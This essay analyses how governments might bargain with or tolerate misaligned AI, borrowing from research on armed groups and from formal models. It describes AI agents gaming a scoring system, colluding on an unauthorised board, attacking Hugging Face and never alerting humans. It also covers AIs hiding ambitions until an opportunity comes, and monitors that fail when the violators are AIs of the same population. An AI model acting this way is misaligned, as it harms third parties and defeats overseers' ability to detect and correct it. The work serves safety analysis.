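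A government could grant some of these demands more easily than others. Leaving an AI in existence may be a small concession. Freedom from modification is a larger one, because officials would give up their means of correcting the AI. Only the demand for resources might be unlimited.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a misaligned AI probably could not be satisfied. If an AI has many goals, one goal that it can never fully satisfy is enough to make it want everything. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a car red might spend ever more energy making sure the car was red and building defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

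People also could not rely on an AI to spare them just because doing so would use few of its resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take about 0.000000045% of its energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Arnault does not give people that amount just because they ask.

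The comparison with Arnault fits an AI that has nothing to lose by refusing. If a stranger could do more than $77.18 of damage to his fortune, paying might be sensible. The AI with the red car also has something to lose, because grabbing resources could start a fight that destroys the AI and leaves the car unguarded. Its wish for certainty gives it a reason to go to war only if it is nearly certain to win.

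In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help AIs achieve their goals, that AIs will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but many would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim about permanent disempowerment. This does not show that a misaligned AI would have limited aims, but one that pursued some power and stopped well short of total control would resemble the armed groups that states tolerate.

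Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's formal model, an agent with randomly chosen final goals would often be likely to choose the option that gives it more power. In many situations, though, we can't tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that governments could still badly damage has no such chance, so instrumental convergence is least useful for predicting the behaviour of the AIs that governments are most able to bargain with.

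### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Some unintended goals might be limited from the start. *Agenda* gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot persona that enjoys swearing at users. At present its best strategy is to hide. It could instead offer to flag its own appearances and cooperate with safety measures if its developers let it write rude blog posts for people who choose to read them.

A more likely case is an AI that wants a high score on its current task. Developers can easily provide high scores, and an AI that cares only about the current task has no use for long-term power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers grant such wishes as long as they do not catch the AI acting dangerously. To find the right reward, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, for example, a 99% chance of the easily provided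 outcome it wanted most, then adjust the reward until the AI was indifferent. An AI with only easily satisfied goals would then rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability it assigned to developers continuing to provide the reward. If it put that probability at 90%, it would need about an 89% chance of success.

Satisfying the AI's limited aims could backfire if it also had ambitious ones. Suppose 90% of its unintended motivation is a desire for scores and 10% is a desire for power. Once the developers guaranteed its scores, the AI could focus on gaining power, although the fear of losing its scores would still restrain it. Redwood Research also expects the method to fail with AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

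Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, has argued that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who cared only about consumption would take few resources, so an AI with a bounded goal would gain little by taking what they had. If the AI's goal is unbounded, how much it gives up by sparing people depends on whether their needs shrink as fast as its uses for resources grow.

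### How much an AI would have to care about people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) puts this dependence into a formula. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's capability, *κ*, is how much of its own goal it can achieve with the whole unit. The AI gives human welfare a weight of *α*, between 0 and 1, and its own goal a weight of 1 − *α*.

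Suppose the AI is fully independent, so it could achieve just as much without people. Let *x* be the share that would make people as well off as they were before AI, and let *b* be their welfare at that level. Giving up *x* costs the AI *κx* of its goal, which it weights at 1 − *α*. It gains *b* in human welfare, weighted at *α*. It would rather give people that share than nothing only if *αb* is at least (1 − *α*)*κx*, which rearranges to:

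*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + *b*)

In Mohseni's calculations *b* is about 0.632. The required weight then depends heavily on what happens to *x*:

| Capability, *κ* | Minimum *α* if people always need a tenth of resources | Minimum *α* if their share shrinks as *κ* grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 (*x* = 0.1) |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 (*x* = 0.01) |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 (*x* = 0.001) |

The figures depend on the units chosen for welfare and for the AI's goal, so an *α* of 0.61 has no meaning by itself. The important difference is that only one column approaches 1, which would mean near-perfect alignment. Mohseni's conclusion that near-perfect alignment is necessary depends on what the paper calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as capability grows, the AI's gain from another unit of resources outstrips people's gain without bound. When Mohseni ran the model on more than 16,000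 combinations of settings and removed this premise, capability had no effect on the required weight.

There is a limit to how little of the Earth people could live on. Housing eight billion people at Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 per square kilometre would take about six million square kilometres, or 4% of the world's land. Farming now uses more than 40% of habitable land. Better technology could reduce these figures, but people would probably still need more than a thousandth of the Earth's resources. A thousandth of the solar system's resources would be ample, so *x* could become very small if the AI expanded into space without first using up the Earth.

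Mohseni's benchmark is human welfare before AI, a much higher standard than toleration requires. A government deciding whether to tolerate an AI would compare a truce with a fight. Suppose people would lose 80% of their pre-AI welfare in a fight, and a tenth of all resources would restore that welfare in full. Under Mohseni's formula for welfare, people would prefer any share of resources above about 1.4% to fighting. An independent AI that cared nothing for people (*α* = 0) would concede that much if people could destroy more than 1.4% of its potential output. To keep their old standard of living, people would have to be able to destroy more than 10%. A truce with such an AI could therefore hold while leaving people far worse off than before.

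Mohseni also finds that an AI with a bounded goal can still conflict with people, because they may value the power to correct it, while the AI has an instrumental demand for freedom from modification. Let *c* be the weight people place on that power, *ρ* the chance that they would use it if they had full control, and *g* the value the AI gets from its goal under the agreement. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if *α* is at least *ρg*/(*ρg* + *c*). With *g* at 1 and *c* at 0.25, the minimum *α* is 0.5 when the chance of correction is 25% and 0.8 when correction is certain. Greater capability does not raise this minimum, but more effective oversight does, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

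### Telling a limited aim from a hidden one

A government would have to infer an AI's aims from what it said and did. An ambitious AI has a reason to claim modest aims, and an AI with modest but unintended aims may deny having any. When Redwood Research tried its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. It refused to choose in one of two trials, and in the other it reluctantly picked a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. An AI without hidden goals might give these answers, but so might one hiding goals that it expected its developers to disapprove of.

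Good conduct also doesn't prove that an AI's aims are limited. Forethought warns that an AI that wanted vast resources could behave cautiously throughout training and rebel once it had a real opportunity. Governments have misread restraint by armed groups in a similar way. Israel treated Hamas as contained in Gaza for years while the group prepared the attack of 7 October 2023.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI's restraint conceals unlimited aims. If an AI with such aims would have a 20% chance of breaking its limits each year, five years without a breach would reduce their estimate to about 3.5%. If it would instead wait for an opportunity that had not yet come, the estimate would stay at 10%. A more capable AI is more likely to recognise that waiting is worthwhile, so a record without breaches is less reassuring for more capable AIs, which could also do more harm.

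## Supporters and dependence on people

Governments often cannot tell what rebel leaders privately want, but a group's supporters can restrain it whatever its leaders want. An armed group needs recruits, shelter and money, and the people who provide them, its constituency, can stop doing so. These supporters also give the government a reason to come to terms, because attacking the group may anger voters or hurt people whose support officials need.

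A misaligned AI might need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair machines, even though it would not need soldiers or safe houses. That dependence could serve some of the same functions as an armed group's constituency.

### How supporters restrain an armed group

A group that expects to hold territory for a long time has reason to govern it tolerably well. Brookings' *Local Orders in an Age of International Disorder* explains that people who see a group's rule as legitimate obey it more or less willingly. The group spends less on controlling them and collects more taxes, supplies, recruits and intelligence. In Mexico, the Sinaloa cartel paid for social services and handouts, while the Zetas ruled through brutality alone. But groups that need local support are not always gentle, and many people accept brutal rulers as legitimate if the alternatives seem worse.

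Jessica Stanton's *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016) examines how governments and rebels treated civilians in civil wars between 1989 and 2010, including six conflicts in detail. Many rebel groups largely avoided attacking civilians, and Stanton argues that they did so to win support at home and diplomatic backing abroad. The effect of wanting support is hard to separate from the effect of a group's beliefs, since a humane cause might both attract supporters and discourage massacres.

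Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) compares rebels in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru to examine how groups behave when they do not need civilians' money. Uganda's National Resistance Army had little outside funding, so it had to bargain with villagers for food and recruits, and it disciplined fighters who abused them. Renamo, in Mozambique, got money and weapons from Rhodesia and later South Africa. It attracted recruits who wanted quick rewards and used much more indiscriminate violence. Renamo's sponsors also wanted to destabilise Mozambique, which may explain some of the brutality. A handful of cases is not enough to establish how much the funding mattered.

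An AI that could steal cryptocurrency or earn money anonymously online would be more like Renamo than the Ugandan rebels. It could buy what it needed from people who knew nothing about its aims, and would lose little if the public turned against it.

### Protection without restraint

Some supporters protect an armed group from the state without restraining it. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos argue in *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013) that this happened in Colombia. In their model, paramilitary groups can force people to vote for the politicians the groups prefer, and a politician who benefits has less reason to eliminate the groups.

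Colombia's main paramilitary forces united in 1997. In 2001 their leaders met politicians at Santa Fé de Ralito and signed a secret pact, after which paramilitaries began to interfere systematically in national elections. Acemoglu and colleagues compared election results from 1991 to 2006 in the quarter of municipalities that had the most paramilitary attacks per person with results in the rest. After 2001, the Senate vote share of new parties, many of them linked to paramilitaries, rose by about 16 percentage points more in the high-attack areas. Allowing for differences in poverty, geography and earlier voting reduced the gap to between 8 and 12 points, which is still large compared with the 25% or so of the vote that these parties had averaged before.

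President Álvaro Uribe appears to have benefited too. Between 1998 and 2006, the winning presidential candidate's vote share rose by about 11 points more in the high-attack areas than elsewhere, or by 4 to 6 points more with the same adjustments. Paramilitaries stayed more active in places where Uribe had done well in 2002. Each additional 10 points of Uribe's vote share was associated with 0.014 more attacks per 1,000 residents over the next three years, about 7% of the average in municipalities with paramilitaries. The link was strongest where the previous conservative president had done badly, which is where Uribe would have most needed the paramilitaries' help.

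The persistence estimate is only marginally significant, and Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about inferring cause and effect. They do not argue that Uribe was formally allied with the paramilitaries, and he later extradited fourteen of their leaders to the United States. But by May 2009 almost a third of Colombia's legislators were under investigation, under arrest or convicted over paramilitary links. The FARC guerrillas had no consistent effect on voting, and Uribe intensified the war against them.

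The voters in these areas had little power over the paramilitaries. A resident of San Onofre said that a local commander drew two councillors' names from a bag and threatened to kill them, along with other people chosen at random, if a favoured candidate lost. In other places paramilitaries collected people's identity cards and voted in their place. The politicians who gained from this had the power to restrain the paramilitaries but little reason to do so.

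### Who might support an AI

OpenAI has already faced organised opposition to retiring a model. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, a model to which many users had become emotionally attached, with GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users again campaigned to keep it, but OpenAI removed it as planned.

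The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. They show that users can make a shutdown commercially awkward, but attachment to a product gives a model much weaker support than a constituency would. The users could cancel their subscriptions, but they did not control the servers, and OpenAI could offer them another model. GPT-4o had no organisation to direct its supporters or bargain on their behalf. The users also did not restrain GPT-4o, since they asked OpenAI to keep it without asking the model to behave differently in return for their support.

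Other supporters might have more to offer an AI:

| Possible supporter | What it could do for an AI | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users | Protest, or vote against politicians who want a shutdown | Subscriptions and attention |
| Dependent firms | Lobby against a shutdown that would halt their business | Payments, data or computing power |
| Hired workers | Repair machines, receive deliveries and open accounts | Their labour |
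| A sheltering state | Supply chips and electricity, and deter an attack | Electricity, chips and protection |

A supporter can restrain an AI only if they are able to withhold something the AI needs and want it to behave better. A hospital network that relied on an AI for scheduling might oppose a shutdown even if the AI were defrauding banks. Hired workers might not know who employed them, and those who did know might care only about being paid, like the recruits who joined Renamo for quick rewards.

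A state sheltering an AI would have the most power over it, because the state could cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory. But it might use that power only for its own benefit. China arms the Wa army and helps to protect it from Myanmar's generals, but that gives China no reason to stop the Wa from selling drugs elsewhere. A government sheltering an AI might similarly forbid it to attack domestic companies while ignoring its attacks on foreign ones. Other governments would then have to tolerate the AI or confront its host, whose support would have made the AI harder to remove without making it safe.

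### How much an AI would have to need people

An AI with no supporters could still have a reason to treat people well if it needed their work. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to need them. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI does not care about people. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human cooperation. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces *θ*. If it leaves people a share *x* large enough for them to keep working, it is fully productive with what remains and produces 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*.

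People need some share, *x*ₕ, to be as well off as they were before AI. They also need a share, *x*ₛ, to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses. Both sides can gain only if the AI is willing to give up more than the larger of these:

*θ* < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x*ₛ)

If *x*ₕ is 0.1 and *x*ₛ is 0.05, the limit is 0.9. An AI with an independence of 0.8 could leave people 0.15 and produce 0.85, so both would gain. An AI with an independence of 0.95 would do better without people, because it would produce 0.95 alone but at most 0.9 if it left them enough to live as well as before.

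The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because an AI a thousand times more capable would produce a thousand times as much both with people's help and without it. The exchange would end if something replaced human work, such as robots that could build chips and power stations. Mohseni compares people's position to that of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the animals could still pull as much as before.

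An AI that did need people might still give them little. In the same example, people need only a 0.05 share of resources to keep working, half of what would restore their old standard of living. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only that share, even if it depended on them completely. Under Mohseni's formula, their welfare would then be about 62% of what it was before AI, and they would accept the offer unless refusing left them better off. Villagers benefited from the Ugandan rebels' dependence on them partly because they could refuse to help.

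The threat of damage, which can win concessions even from a fully independent AI, would add to people's leverage. If a breakdown in relations would cost an AI with an independence of 0.95 a tenth of its potential output, it would concede up to 0.15 of that output instead of 0.05, which is more than the 0.1 people need. This would be a form of armed toleration, because the AI would still prefer a world without people. It would keep the peace partly because it needed their work and partly because it feared the damage they could do.

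### Suppliers that an AI can replace

The fact that an AI depends on people does not mean that any particular group has power over it. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Suppose an AI needs one electricity supplier and ten can serve it. If one demands stricter limits on the AI's behaviour, another can offer electricity without them. No single supplier could restrain the AI, even if it could not run for an hour without human help.

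An AI's suppliers would have leverage over it only if they acted together, or if one of them controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere. The Wa soldiers who overthrew the leaders of the Communist Party of Burma had this kind of leverage, because the leaders had no other army to put down the mutiny.

For an AI, the equivalent might be control of advanced chips or the factories that make them. Such control would not necessarily benefit everyone. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls the inputs an AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares nothing for people. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI cares about them. The elite would be in a similar position to Colombian politicians who owed their seats to paramilitaries. It could restrain the AI on other people's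 behalf, but might prefer to keep the benefits and let the AI do as it liked elsewhere.

Competition can also help people if several AIs bid against each other for the same human workers. This can raise people's share to at most 1 − *θ*, because beyond that point the winning AI would do better alone. But AIs that are copies of one model might agree not to bid against each other.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

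Under current law, an AI has little to gain from cooperating with people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage their interests, as corporations can. The purpose is to make people safer, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

The argument begins with a game in which people and a misaligned AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or otherwise taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals.

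| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

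Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects an assumption that attacking first is advantageous, because the winner takes the resources the loser would have used. That may be wrong for an AI that people cannot reliably remove. If a surprise attack were so destructive or so likely to fail that it was worth only 2,800 to either side, neither would want to attack an opponent that was leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game also leaves out limited violence, which governments and armed groups often use without starting an all-out war.

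Threatening the AI with punishment would not change the result, since it already expects people to shut it down if they can. A right not to be shut down would give it something to lose, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that the AI would believe the promise. Honouring the right takes value from people and gives it to the AI, so people would be tempted to withdraw it whenever they stood to lose a lot by keeping it. The *Model Amnesty Project* relies mainly on such a promise and faces the same problem.

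A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. If nobody can enforce the agreement, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying and the seller by taking the money without delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they do not trade. If a court makes anyone who breaks the agreement pay compensation, both do better by keeping it. An AI might use such a contract to exchange a new medical treatment for computing power.

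Salib and Goldstein rely on large numbers of small contracts between people and an AI, which courts could enforce. Each would make both parties slightly better off, and attacking would mean losing all the later ones. A single contract not to attack each other would not be enough, because if the AI broke it by permanently disempowering humanity, nobody would be left to take it to court. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and courts could take that wealth away if it committed fraud or violence. The Wa army's drug income gives it a similar reason to keep its truce.

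In the game above, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 more than it would from peace, so future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to remove the temptation. Suppose trade is worth 200 a year, and each side values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait. Trade that goes on forever is then worth 4,000, which is enough, but trade that ends after ten years is worth only about 1,540. An AI that expected to replace human workers within a decade would therefore have much less reason to keep the peace than one that expected to need them indefinitely.

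Even valuable trade would not make peace certain. If the gains come only when neither side attacks, a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. Both peace and war would then be stable outcomes, and a government that feared an attack might strike an AI that would have preferred to trade. Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic, and expect the long-run gains from trade to far exceed anything either side could seize in a war.

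An AI's trading partners might also become its supporters. Firms that bought its services and people who sold it their labour would lose money if a government destroyed it, so they would have a reason to oppose an attack. Their ability to restrain the AI would depend on whether it could find other partners, and a right to contract with anyone willing would make them easier to replace.

### AIs that need nothing from people

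Like Goldstein's bargaining model, the proposal covers only AIs of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein leave out models such as GPT-4 because people can switch them off at will. They also leave out AIs strong enough to reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

They expect many AIs that are better than people at everything to remain in the moderate group, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can do an hour of research worth $1,000 or an hour of cleaning worth $50, while a person can do an hour of cleaning worth $20. The AI is better at cleaning, but each hour it spends cleaning costs it $1,000 of research. It does better to hire the person to clean, even though the person takes longer.

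This shows that human work can stay useful to an AI, but not that it would be worth the resources needed to keep people alive and well. Suppose a person's work adds $20,000 a year to an AI's output, but the land and energy that support that person would add $50,000 if the AI used them itself. The AI would gain more by hiring the person than by leaving them idle, but it would gain most by taking their resources. Mohseni makes the same point in terms of independence. Comparative advantage keeps *θ* below 1, but people need 1 − *θ* to be greater than the share of resources they live on.

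Legal rights would not make up for an AI's lack of dependence on people. As Mohseni argues in reply to Salib and Goldstein, rights to trade keep the peace only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement, and the gains from trading with people disappear when it no longer needs them. A court could still protect people after that if it could impose large enough losses on the AI. But people would have to be able to enforce the court's judgments themselves or rely on another AI to do so, and that AI would need its own reason to side with them.

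## Leaders, copies and splinter groups

A truce with an armed group depends heavily on its leader. The government can threaten to kill or imprison the leader, who then has a personal reason to avoid a war. The leader can also order followers to respect the truce and punish those who don't. Bao Youxiang, who still commanded the Wa army thirty years after its truce began, had a lot to lose from renewed fighting and enough authority to stop subordinates from starting it.

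A misaligned AI running as many copies might have nobody in this position, and deleting one copy might hardly matter to the rest.

### What happens when governments remove leaders

Political scientists disagree about whether killing or capturing leaders weakens armed groups. In a 2009 article, Jenna Jordan examined 298 attacks on leaders from 1945 onwards, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70% of the groups that had not lost leaders this way collapsed, a higher rate than among groups that had. But governments may try hardest to remove the leaders of the strongest groups, which would be more likely to survive anyway. Jordan also warned that surviving groups may become more lethal under younger, more radical leaders.

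Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), tried to get around this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916 the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa reportedly drank at least half a cup of coffee that American agents had poisoned, and became only slightly ill. In a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts on top leaders, 46 of them successful. A war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The government was also 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in an average year. Removing a leader also seemed to reduce deaths and attacks, but those results were statistically significant only after Johnston adjusted for region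 and the type of attempt.

In the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, Bryan Price, an American army officer, studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 with a method medical researchers use to compare patients' survival. Each group had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, and the data included 204 killings or captures of leaders. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that had not. The effect halved over ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty. Groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned, died naturally or lost a power struggle, which suggests that much of the damage came from the difficulty of replacing a leader.

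Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, criticised both studies. Only about 30% of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years, and something else may have ended those that lasted much longer. Johnston left out attacks on lieutenants and everything after 2003. Jordan also objected that Johnston's main comparison leaves out groups that governments never targeted. Johnston had partly addressed this by comparing years with an attempt to similar years without one, and the estimates were almost the same. Some of the disagreement may reflect different samples, because most datasets of terrorist groups require attacks on civilians and Johnston's dataset of insurgencies does not.

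Jordan's later book, which TNSR (2021) reviewed, covers more than 1,000 removals of leaders across 180 groups. It attributes a group's survival to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Hamas had all three to some degree, and its leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, according to NDU Press (2023).

Jordan and Price agree that removing a leader does little to a group more than twenty years old. Many tolerated groups are at least that old, so killing their leaders would probably not destroy them. None of these studies measured whether groups that survived the loss of a leader later kept a truce.

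### Losing the person who could keep a promise

Killing a leader can remove the only person able to hold followers to a deal. Price notes in a Belfer Center brief that removing drug kingpins has often produced more cartels and more violence. A government that had an understanding with one cartel might then need one with each of its successors. Followers can also retaliate without a leader's orders. After Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, was assassinated, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people. Jenna Jordan argues that such attacks can show that a group still functions.

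A living leader may also fail to control everyone in the group. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman used "spoilers" to mean leaders and factions that see a peace as a threat to their power, beliefs or interests and use violence to undermine it. Some sign the agreement and then cheat, while others stay outside it. Stedman thought a concession might satisfy a spoiler with limited aims, but not one that wanted total power.

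The Naga conflict shows how a group that rejects a peace deal can become the main party the government has to negotiate with. In 1975 representatives of the Naga National Council signed an accord with the Indian government. Isak Chishi Swu and Thuingaleng Muivah rejected it, and in 1980 they helped found a new organisation that kept fighting. It later split, and India has had a ceasefire with their faction, the NSCN-IM, since 1997.

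A government therefore has to be careful about threatening a leader. Threats discourage a breach of the truce, but carrying them out may leave nobody to negotiate with. If the government does nothing after a breach, the leader may stop believing its threats.

### Threatening an AI that has copies

Suppose a rebel leader values staying alive and in command at 100 and could gain 5 by breaking a truce. A 10% chance of being killed in response is an expected loss of 10, which is enough to deter the leader from breaking it.

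Now suppose an AI runs as 1,000 equally useful copies and values them at 100 in total. A 10% chance of losing one copy is an average loss of only 0.01. To outweigh a gain of 5, the government would have to put more than half the copies at the same 10% risk. Even that would not be enough if the AI could restart the deleted copies on the same machines within minutes. Losing the machines would be more serious, because chips and power supplies are much harder to replace than software. A credible 10% chance of losing every copy would deter this AI just as well as it deterred the rebel leader, though a government may have no reliable way to destroy an AI that has spread widely.

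This calculation assumes that the copies share a goal and do not care which of them survive. If each copy cares mainly about finishing its own task, deletion again punishes the individual copy. A government could deter such copies individually, but it could not expect one copy to keep a promise made by another.

Identical copies have some advantages as parties to a truce. Because they have the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), they are likely to make the same choice in the same situation. If one would keep a promise, the others probably would too, without a leader to discipline them. Mohseni notes that copies of one model may bargain as a single party.

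Copies of an AI rarely stay in the same situation. One might read that the government is preparing an attack while another reads that it is not. A copy that manages a power station would face different temptations from one that trades cryptocurrency. Further training could also change a copy's weights, and it would then no longer strictly be a copy of the others.

The similarity between copies can also make a breach more dangerous. A rebel officer who wants to mutiny has to win over other officers with different interests and loyalties, but an argument that persuades one copy of an AI to break a truce might persuade thousands of others as soon as they read it.

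### How AI agents cooperated in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence of how copies behave together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from two AI safety organisations found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

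About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test gave them a common aim. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they looked for a way to trick the scoring system and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

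Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, by running experiments that were likely to end their own runs and sending back what they learned. One agreed to do this although it could have kept working for a long time. Threatening to delete such an agent might not deter it. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Another volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, and as far as METR could tell, it went ahead only after other agents pressed it to keep its word.

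The agents developed a kind of leadership within a day. One agent began handing out work and for a time sent about a tenth of all assignments. As it became less active, other coordinators took over much of the organising. Agents also invented rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. One agent dropped the idea of emailing a stranger to ask for access to data after another objected on ethical grounds. In other cases agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

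Copies did not all make the same choice. METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another that took part but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. None of the agents alerted a human, and the researchers found only three to six that considered it. A government could not count on dissenting copies to warn it that the others were about to break a truce.

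The attack slowed after all eleven of its main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July. It is impossible to tell how much their loss contributed, because a large share of the other agents stopped at about the same time and the search had not produced much. The slowdown is therefore not clear evidence that removing leaders works on AIs.

The incident shows that copies of a model can organise themselves quickly without prior agreement. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep a truce. The agents cooperated to get something nearly all of them wanted, whereas a truce would require each to give something up. They were also a small minority of the agents in the test, and those that never found the board might have behaved differently. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain why they followed requests so readily. METR relied heavily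 on AI systems to read the records and warns that these systems often made mistakes.

### How violators could spread

Even if most copies keep a truce at first, those that break it may multiply faster. Mohseni models this as a contest between two variants of an AI. Compliant AIs leave people a share *x* of their resources and keep 1 − *x*. Violators leave people nothing, but monitors catch each violator with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so violators keep 1 − *σq* on average. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, so violators spread whenever *σq* is less than *x*.

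The result changes if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. As violators become more common, more of the monitors are violators too, and they do not report each other. If *z* is the proportion of violators and *q*₀ is the chance of detection when there are almost none, the chance of detection falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*). Violators then start to spread once *z* exceeds:

1 − *x* / (*σq*₀)

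Suppose, as an illustration, that compliant AIs give up 0.1 of their resources and the average penalty starts at 0.2:

| Violators in the population | Average penalty | Violators keep | Compliant AIs keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Violators keep less than compliant AIs and die out when they make up less than 50% of the population, but above 50% they keep more and eventually take over. Their growth just above the threshold is slow, so a 60% share would rise to only about 60.5% after one round. But a single software update that changed the behaviour of 60% of the copies would put the population above the threshold at once.

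Doubling the initial penalty to 0.4 would raise the threshold to 75%. Demanding more from compliant AIs would lower the threshold, and if they had to give up 0.25 while the penalty stayed at 0.2, violators would spread from the start. A government could therefore enforce its truce more easily by asking for modest concessions. Monitors from outside the AI population, which Mohseni recommends, would remove the threshold because their numbers would not shrink as violators spread, but they would still have to be good at catching violations.

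In the model, a penalty is any loss, including a developer retiring a variant or a customer ceasing to use it. A developer cannot retire an uncontrolled AI, so governments and customers would have to impose more of the penalties.

The model also assumes that variants compete for resources and that those with more resources make more copies. This may not apply to an AI that decides centrally which copies to run. Such an AI might delete any that had changed, since copies with different goals would be rivals. It would then be disciplining its copies as a rebel leader disciplines followers, which would benefit people if it wanted the truce to last. Goldstein suggests that separate AIs could do something similar by using cyberattacks to punish those that broke collective decisions, or by paying for an AI police force. Such enforcement would help AIs keep a promise, but it would also make them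 more capable of fighting a war.

An agreement with the most cooperative AI would not be enough if others remained outside it. In another of Mohseni's results, several AIs care about people to different degrees, and each would rather let the others provide for people. The AIs that give less grow faster. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to a level that leaves them no better off than before AI.

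### Why a promise may not bind a successor

An armed group's promise can outlast the leader who made it if the organisation has rules for choosing successors and passing on orders. Jordan argues that such routines help groups survive the loss of a leader. The same routines could make a group a more reliable party to a truce, because a government would not have to renegotiate with every new commander.

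The July agents showed that an AI can pass on its work. The agent that had started the main message board later met another agent with the same task and much more time left. It sent that agent its notes and handed over the research. The successor thanked it, skipped the work already done and expanded the project. But the two had almost certainly started from the same instructions, and both were trying to pass the same test. The successor used the notes because they were useful to it, and it might have ignored a promise that wasn't useful to it.

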